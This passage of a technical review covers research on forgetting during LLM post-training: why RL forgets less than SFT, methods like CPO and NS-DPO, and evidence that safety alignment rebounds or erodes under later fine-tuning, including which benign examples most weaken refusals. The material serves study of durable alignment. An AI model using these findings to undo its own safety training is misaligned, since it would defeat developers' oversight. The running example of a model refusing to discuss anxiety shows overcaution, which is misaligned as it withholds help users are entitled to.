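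*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. Even when every example is correct, SFT also fits the examples' writing style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Like most work on continual learning, the analysis assumes that correct answers stay correct.

### Whose answers the model learns from

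RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. It uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it currently is, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
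| Fixed answers from other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE reinforces the model's own correct answers and ignores the rest. SimPO, a preference-training loss related to DPO, here compared a correct answer with an incorrect one from another model. 1–0 REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) rather than from learning from wrong answers.

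There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model samples answers and discards the wrong ones, the distribution of the remaining answers is closer in KL divergence to the model's own than any other distribution that is always correct. In the digit example, this step raises the probability of each even label from 18% to 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated RL updates lead to the fully successful model closest to the original, even without a KL penalty. The proof requires a reward of 0 or 1 and a family of models with a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

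### Forward and reverse KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL forgets less, but their explanation starts from the fact that SFT and RL minimise KL divergence to the target in opposite directions. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $\pi$ the one in training, SFT minimises the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Both compare the model in training with the target, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured its distance from the starting model.

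The usual intuition is that SFT should forget less. Forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to outputs that are common in the target distribution, so minimising it spreads the model's probability over everything in the target. Reverse KL is large when the model often produces outputs that are rare in the target, so a model can keep it fairly low by concentrating on one part of the target and ignoring the rest.

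Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the intuition with a simulation that represented behaviour as bell curves. The target had two humps: an old one at −3 with 75% of the probability, and a new one at 3.5 with 25%. They first gave the model a single hump, close to the old one. To learn most of the new behaviour, the model had to stretch or move that hump, and it forgot much of the old behaviour as a result. Overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, so the intuition was right.

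They then gave the model two humps, a setup they consider closer to a real language model. One hump was near the old behaviour and the other was at 0.5, some distance from the new target. Reverse KL moved the second hump to the target and left the first mostly intact. Forward KL stretched the second hump and took probability from the first, reducing the overlap by 0.12. With a lower learning rate, the model trained with forward KL failed to learn the new behaviour. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new target further away.

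A simpler example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a model gives old kinds of answer 75% of the time and a new kind 25%, and every SFT example is of the new kind. The part of the loss that depends on this split is minus the logarithm of the new kind's share, which is 1.39 at the start, 0.69 at an even split and 0 once the old answers have disappeared. The reverse KL to a target that keeps the 75–25 split is 0 at the start, 0.14 at an even split and 1.39 once the old answers have disappeared.

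In this example, the direction of the KL matters less than what the target includes. Forward KL to the same 75–25 target would also be zero at the start, but the SFT examples cover only the new behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that the share of old behaviour shrinks steadily to zero with forward KL, while reverse KL preserves the old behaviour if the target explicitly includes it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can learn a new task without forgetting if the loss also covers past data.

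### Ruling out other explanations

Chen, Razin and colleagues also trained real models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was either following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). They tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics problems and two safety datasets. The table shows the change in percentage points on the new task, followed by the average change on all the other tests.

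| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

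REINFORCE, an older RL method, caused little forgetting even though it lacks GRPO's advantage estimator, which compares each answer with its group. Other researchers had suggested that this kind of comparison protects old skills. Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less too, which could explain why they forgot little. But when Qwen was trained on Countdown, REINFORCE and SFT produced about the same gain on the new task, while SFT lost 29 points elsewhere and REINFORCE lost none.

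The team also ran GRPO without its KL penalty, and the trade-off was about the same, except for Llama models on IFEval. This rules out the penalty as the main protection against forgetting and agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, whose language models forgot little under RL without one. It also weakens the simulation as an explanation, because the penalty is what makes the starting model part of RL's target. Without the penalty, only sampling from the current model keeps training close to the old behaviour.

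Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen, Razin and colleagues tested how recent the model's answers have to be. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. They tested this with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well. *TMS* (2026) similarly reduces forgetting without a reward by keeping the training answers in line with the model as it changes.

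The old self-written answers failed even though filtering a model's own answers should give the correct distribution closest to the model's own. A model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of answers can end up far from the distribution that produced them. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL divergence of 39 after training on its own old answers to MMLU questions, compared with 4 after GRPO.

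### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their models, methods and tasks the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting. After GRPO on Countdown, the small Llama model had a KL divergence of 71 but had lost nothing. After training on its own old answers to MMLU questions, the smallest Qwen model had a divergence of only 3 but had lost 14 points. The link may be weaker partly because KL divergences on different tasks aren't comparable.

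Other results are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found almost identical values for an SFT run that retained 83% of earlier performance and a run that retained 95%, in which a teacher model guided the learner on its own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in a small Qwen model, RL left more of the existing circuits intact than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence is a useful warning sign when comparing runs on one task, but it does not measure damage directly.

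### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues challenged the idea that RL naturally resists forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text, on five tasks in a row: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models initially did poorly, because a model may seem to remember what it learned from a task when it already had the skill from pretraining.

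The table shows average accuracy just after the model learned each task and at the end of training, along with backward transfer calculated from the scores at each stage. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Method | 4B, just after | 4B, at the end | 4B, backward transfer | 2B, just after | 2B, at the end | 2B, backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
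| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 57.5 | 35.3 | −27.8 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 55.9 | 44.3 | −14.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 48.8 | 42.3 | −8.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 64.7 | 49.9 | −18.5 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | 65.3 | 53.8 | −14.4 |

Models trained with RL forgot a lot, though less than those trained with SFT. Measured by backward transfer, models trained with GRPO or GSPO without a KL penalty forgot about half to two thirds as much as the SFT models, and those trained with GRPO and the penalty forgot a little under a third as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the SFT models learned to answer directly while the RL models reasoned step by step.

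The KL penalty did not reliably improve final accuracy, raising it on the 4-billion-parameter model but lowering it on the 2-billion-parameter one. The team did not test it on the 8-billion-parameter model. The penalty did improve backward transfer at both sizes tested, but the smaller model had learned much less in the first place.

Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to where the penalty applies. GRPO measures how far the model moves on prompts from the current task, but forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

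$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token from the old model on the old task. With a reward between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, the reward can fall by at most 0.1. For the 2,048 tokens that the team allowed in training, a divergence of 0.001 already puts the limit above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The formula shows which divergence matters, but is too loose to predict how much a model will forget.

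### Continual policy optimization

Measuring divergence on old tasks requires old data, which a developer may no longer have. Continual policy optimization (CPO) tries to protect old behaviour without it. Close to the old weights $\tilde\theta$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\tilde\theta)^\top F(\theta-\tilde\theta),$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the old model's outputs are to changes in its weights. This is the curvature from the earlier example, so moving a sensitive weight does more damage than moving an insensitive one.

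Calculating $F$ would also require old data, so CPO instead uses how far each weight moved during a task. After each task, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set. Luo and colleagues protected the top 2.5% in each block of weights after every task, or 10% in the smallest model. During later tasks, CPO adds a penalty proportional to the distance the protected weights move.

The choice of weights to protect is essential. With a random protected set of the same size, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 56.2%, hardly better than with GSPO alone. The form of the penalty also matters. Penalising the square of each weight's movement instead gave an accuracy of only 57.4%, compared with 67.3% for CPO. A squared penalty barely discourages small movements, which can add up. This result fits poorly with the theory, which also leads to a squared penalty, though one that scales each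 squared movement by the weight's sensitivity.

CPO worked about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, but much less well on the smallest model, where navigation accuracy still fell to 24% by the end and backward transfer was about the same as with plain GRPO. CPO could also hinder training when a new policy reverses an old preference, because the weights that changed most when the model learned the old preference may be the ones that now have to change back.

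### Do the studies disagree?

The studies agree that RL forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues, and Chen, Razin and colleagues, each taught a model one new task and checked mostly for abilities it already had. Luo and colleagues taught five tasks and checked whether the model kept each new skill. The longer sequence can't fully explain the forgetting they found under RL, because the 4-billion-parameter model's navigation accuracy under GRPO fell from 46% to 11% after just one further task. Newly learned skills may be more fragile than those from pretraining. The tasks were also less familiar to the model, and in a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, RL forgot more when the target was further away, which is consistent with unfamiliar tasks causing more forgetting.

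Luo and colleagues say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit part of RL's advantage to the KL penalty, but the language-model and robot experiments in Shenfeld and colleagues' *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty. The two groups do disagree about when divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a general predictor, while Luo and colleagues argue that it works only when the old and new tasks are similar enough.

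### From checkable answers to preferences

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, and it may not carry over to preferences. A reward model gives graded and sometimes mistaken scores, while the proof in *RL's Razor* assumes a reward of 0 or 1. Training on preferences may also leave less room to stay close to the old model, because a new preference may be about style, which a mathematics problem leaves open.

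Chen, Razin and colleagues' closest test of preferences was AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4. Llama 8B initially won 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT, it won 23.5% if trained on IFEval, 11.6% if trained on MMLU and 0% if trained on Countdown. After RL, it still won between 41% and 43%. Qwen 7B showed a similar pattern. On-policy training can therefore preserve existing preferences while a model learns a checkable skill, but these results don't show whether it can do so while a model learns a second preference.

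Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on one preference after another, and the outcome depended on how the two were related. Accuracy on coherence fell from 66% to 57% after the model was then trained on verbosity, while accuracy on honesty rose from 82% to 84% after training on instruction-following. Honesty and instruction-following overlapped so much that training on honesty alone had already raised accuracy on instruction-following to 86%. In the earlier runs on helpfulness and then harmlessness, the largest losses were among the pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the right answer.

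All these runs used DPO on fixed pairs, with no on-policy comparison. The SimPO result suggests that DPO should cause roughly as much forgetting as SFT, since SimPO and DPO both train on answers that the current model did not write. But that result comes from chemistry questions, and SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimisation, which collects comparisons of the model's recent answers, between offline DPO and full RL. If on-policy data protects preferences as it protects skills, online methods should cause less forgetting than DPO. None of these studies tests this directly by training a model on the same two preferences in sequence, once with fixed pairs and once with on-policy data.

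Later training of another kind can erode a preference learned through RL. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with RL, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It measured how well they kept their safety reward as they moved further from the safety-trained version. A modified RL objective, designed to keep the reward high despite this movement, preserved safety better than ordinary GRPO.

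On-policy training may also be slow to remove behaviour that a new policy has withdrawn, because it can reinforce only what the model already produces. Suppose the model still refuses the anxiety question 95% of the time. A group of five samples, the size Chen, Razin and colleagues used, would contain a supportive answer in only 23% of cases. A group of 64, as in *RL's Razor*, would contain one in 96%. If the model gave supportive advice only once in 1,000 answers, even a group of 64 would contain one only 6% of the time. When every answer in a group is a refusal, all earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. SFT can still start from a single supportive answer written by someone else.

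## Do models drift back to what they were before alignment?

Training on something new can erode a model's old preferences. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the model then tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge corpus. They call this tendency elasticity. If they are right, an aligned model could lose its alignment even when later training has nothing to do with the preferences it was taught.

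Formally, a model is elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its original state using a much smaller dataset than the one used to align it. Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment. Rebound is the tendency of a more strongly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster when later training pushes the opposite way.

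### The compression argument

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a text probability $p$, a program can use the model to encode that text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A text with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Lower training loss therefore means shorter codes, and Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of all its training data at once.

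They represent each dataset as a tree whose paths are the possible responses, weighted by frequency. A model of limited size can store only the top layers. When it learns several datasets $\mathcal{D}_i$, the frequencies it stores are an average weighted by size:

$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\,p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}.$$

Suppose the pretraining corpus has 1,000,000 texts and the alignment dataset has 1,000. Making the code for each pretraining text one bit longer adds 1,000,000 bits in total, while doing the same for the alignment texts adds only 1,000. A compressor that has to make room for something new therefore adds the fewest bits by giving the alignment texts longer codes.

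The theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment* makes this precise. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining corpus divided by that of the alignment dataset, and let $l$ be the size of a small additional dataset, the disturbance, divided by that of the alignment dataset. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right) \quad\text{for } k \gg 1,\; l \ll 1.$$

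The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". In the example, compression of the alignment data changes roughly a thousand times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

The proof assumes that probability is spread over the possible responses in a Pareto distribution, with the same parameters for every dataset. In such a distribution, a few responses have a large share of the probability and most have very little. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The assumption may fit poorly when the alignment data consist of near-identical refusals, which are much less varied than web text.

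The theorem also describes a model that learns all three datasets together, and its formula does not include the order of training. In practice, pretraining comes first, then alignment, then the disturbance. The signs are also a problem, because the normalised rate is a constant minus the code length. An increase should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. The theorem therefore supports the claim about the relative size of the two changes better than the claim that both changes are losses.

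### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) and one Llama 3 model (8 billion) on three datasets, which covered general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and vice versa.

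Training a model backwards, towards an earlier copy, gave a lower training loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last copies of the smaller Llama 2 model, the loss on general instructions was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. On the safety data the difference was much smaller, 0.285 against 0.288. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model returns more easily, because the answers from earlier copies may be more predictable.

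In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models' own reviews were positive. Copies trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The lower final scores matter because a model that starts higher has further to fall, so a faster drop alone would be weak evidence of rebound. After the initial drop, the decline slowed, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained state. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers.

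Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger models had a steeper initial drop and a slower later decline. TinyLlama models showed the same pattern with more pretraining, over a range of 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. In tests on film reviews, rebound also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage, and when negative reviews came first. Ji and colleagues leave open how quickly the effect grows with model size.

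### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound effect that depends on the model's current answers instead of the size of its pretraining corpus. In the simplest case, with one-token answers that do not affect one another, the rebound term is

$$-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ is the share of the aligned probability that goes to answer $i$. The sum of squares measures narrowness. It is 1 if all aligned answers are the same and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones.

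Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten non-aligned answers. If the aligned answers are all the same refusal, the rebound term is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If they are split evenly among ten refusals, it is only $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. The formula therefore predicts that alignment taught with narrow data is easier to reverse.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for safety on four versions of the same dataset, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles. When models had reached the same level of safety, those trained on narrower data lost it faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In other experiments, models also rebounded in the opposite direction, with misaligned models improving quickly when trained on benign answers. Unlike Ji and colleagues,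 Huang and colleagues found that models quickly returned to their starting level however long the first stage of training had lasted.

Safety training left traces in a model even after its old behaviour returned. Huang and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B safer and then reversed the change until its safety score was back at its starting level. They measured the probability the reversed model assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. In one set of runs, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the original model. After the reversal, it was −1.15 in the model with the shortest safety training and −1.04 in the one with the longest. Models with longer initial training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain these differences.

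### Which examples undo alignment

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They suspected that examples with a large gradient, where the aligned model's prediction is far from the target answer, weaken alignment most. Training on these examples might undo the changes alignment made.

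They fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen and Llama, on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers. They picked the examples with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random set. The table shows how much of the original safety margin survived, measured by changing the weights slightly in 100 random directions and testing the model's safety each time. It also shows each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the pretrained and aligned models, and the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, which was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama before fine-tuning.

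| Model | Examples | Safety margin retained | Unsafe answers | KL, pretrained model | KL, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 62% | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 73% | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Near the median | 83% | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 72% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 78% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
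| Llama 3.1 8B | Near the median | 88% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with the largest gradients left both models closest to their pretrained versions and furthest from their aligned ones, as elasticity predicts. The direction of the gradients is weaker evidence. Bach and colleagues compared it with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In the final layer, large gradients pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the parts the researchers highlight, but the middle layers showed no effect.

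The examples that caused harm were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, with no harmful content. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the examples near the median. An aligned model tends to write at length, so a one-word target produces a large error. This suggests that training a model to give terse answers also disrupts how it refuses, which is a simpler explanation than elasticity.

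Bach and colleagues drop examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch and train on the 20% whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested this method on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers over the four stages.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
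|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA, separate directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. On Qwen 2.5, limiting the size of the gradients alone left the rate at 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters. Picking the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The median method requires 51% more computation. It could also discard the examples that a policy change depends on, because a model that still refuses to discuss anxiety assigns a low probability to supportive advice.

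### Repeated reversals

If alignment is elastic, switching a model back and forth should show which state it returns to more easily. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. They trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 14B on sound and risky answers to 6,000 financial questions. Each run had three phases, either risky–sound–risky or sound–risky–sound. To test the model, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

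The apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the sound and risky answers similar in length. In the original data, the sound answers were much longer. Training on only 40 of them sharply reduced misalignment, and in the risky–sound–risky runs, the second round of risky training failed to bring it back. When the lengths were similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice.

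When answer length was controlled, earlier reversals did not protect the model from being changed again, and there is no good evidence that they made it easier to change. Sound training produced smaller gradients than risky training, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that the model resists misalignment. Answer length could also explain this difference, since Bach and colleagues found that longer answers had smaller gradients.

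These results neither confirm nor refute elasticity. The model had already been aligned before the experiment, so a quick return to sound answers would be a return to its recent aligned state, not to its pretrained state. The study does weaken the case for treating a fast reversal as evidence of elasticity, because a superficial difference between two datasets can also make a reversal fast.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that realignment does not always fully reverse misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, then on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness in the largest model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to its original level. The average for all three sizes fell only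 from 0.71 to 0.43. These scores count the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so they include occasional lapses that averaging the ten answers would hide.

### Loss of plasticity

A model may also become harder to change in any direction. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a model can improve on new data with a fixed amount of training. This differs from forgetting, in which a model loses what it has already learned, and from elasticity, which makes a model easy to change in one particular direction.

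They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. Learning other languages helped at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The number of language blocks before the decline began was approximately

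$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. Extrapolating the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they learned all eight languages together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

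A few thousand short answers add very little to these totals, so a handful of alignment updates is unlikely to cause this kind of decline. Long pretraining could cause it, and a company that keeps updating the same model for years starts with whatever plasticity remains after pretraining. However, the experiment measured language learning, and a small decline in that may not make preferences noticeably harder to change.

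### Are later preferences more fragile?

The compression argument implies that the preference with less data behind it will suffer more, regardless of which came first. If a developer teaches one preference with 100,000 examples and a later one with 1,000, the later one should be more fragile, but preferences taught with equal amounts of data should hold up equally well.

Immediately after an update, the newer preference usually influences the model more, as in the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues. Elasticity concerns what happens when further training disturbs both the old and new preferences. To test for it, researchers would have to teach models two preferences in each order, using equally large and varied datasets, and then train the models on something unrelated. None of the studies discussed here does this.

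Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, offer some evidence that earlier training can have more influence. They tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning set these positions early. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Later preference training usually changed little, though one method, SimPO, still raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers expressed similar values. When they created pairs with a clear contrast, preference training could change the model's positions even though it came after fine-tuning.

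Pretraining can leave lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models given identical later training. Those pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for those pretrained on ordinary data. But extra text about misaligned AI also led to less misalignment than ordinary data did, which is hard to explain as a return to pretrained behaviour. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly found that models whose pretraining data became increasingly misaligned were better aligned after fine-tuning than models pretrained on a balanced mix. The difference appeared only when the researchers probed directly for misaligned answers.

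When a developer changes a policy, the old preference may be easier to restore than the model's test scores suggest, as Huang and colleagues found with safety. A model that has stopped refusing to discuss anxiety could start refusing again after a little training on other refusals, so developers should repeat the test after later updates. Varied examples of supportive advice should make the new behaviour more durable than many copies of one reply would. If the pretraining corpus contained plenty of supportive advice, elasticity might even help the new policy, because the old refusal would be further from what the model first learned.

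## How much should old preference data count against new?

When a company has collected preference comparisons over several years, training on all of them equally gives the old ones too much weight, but deleting the old ones loses whatever information in them is still accurate. Son and colleagues adapted DPO to keep the old comparisons but give them less influence.

In the earlier example of 700 old comparisons and 300 new ones, DPO settles on a 70% preference for the refusal because its loss doesn't depend on the date of a comparison. As the model starts to favour the supportive answer, the loss on the old pairs rises and their gradient pushes the model back harder towards the refusal. Training settles where the old and new gradients balance, with a weight of 0.3 on each old pair and 0.7 on each new pair, for a total of 210 on both sides. The result would be the same if annotators had always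 preferred the refusal but pressed the wrong button 30% of the time.

### Weighting comparisons by age

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on the time $t$ at which somebody made the comparison:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,t) - r(x,y_r,t)\big).$$

Fitting a separate reward for every moment would take a great deal of data. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the method that Son and colleagues propose, estimates only the reward at the current step $T$ and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. Its loss is the DPO loss with a weight on each pair $i$:

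$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,i}|x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,i}|x_i)}\right).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A preference pair from the latest step has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. It needs a date for every pair, but no more computation than DPO.

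Suppose a dataset has the same number of pairs at each of 100 steps, and the preference reverses at step 81. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair 50 steps old has a weight of 0.077, and the new data make up 20% of the pairs but about 65% of the total weight. The table compares this with other discount factors. Its last column shows how many equally weighted steps would average out random labelling errors just as well.

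| $\gamma$ | Weight of a pair 50 steps old | Share of weight on the new data | Equivalent number of equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 20% | 100 |
| 0.97 | 0.218 | 48% | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 65% | 39 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 88% | 19 |

If all the pairs compare the same two answers, the share in the third column is also the fitted probability of preferring the new answer. With a discount factor of 0.97, the model would still slightly prefer the old answer. A steeper discount corrects this but leaves the model with less data to learn from.

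### Sliding windows

A sliding window is a cruder way to favour recent data. It gives every pair inside the window a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Son and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small artificial problem with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true preference stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again.

Ordinary DPO did worst. A window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the final stable period, reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training. Training was slower still with a window of 10 steps because it left so little data. Windows much longer than 33 steps included outdated comparisons, and performance fell. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for every tested $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. A badly chosen discount gives old pairs somewhat too much or too little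 weight, rather than including or excluding them completely as a window does. Son and colleagues did not test sliding windows on language models.

### What drift costs

Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on NS-DPO's regret, which is the average reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for current preferences. The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts $d$ weights on fixed features of the prompt and answer.

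Let $\theta_t^*$ be the ideal weights at step $t$. The drift budget $B_T$ limits how far they can move in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}^*-\theta_t^*\rVert_2 \le B_T.$$

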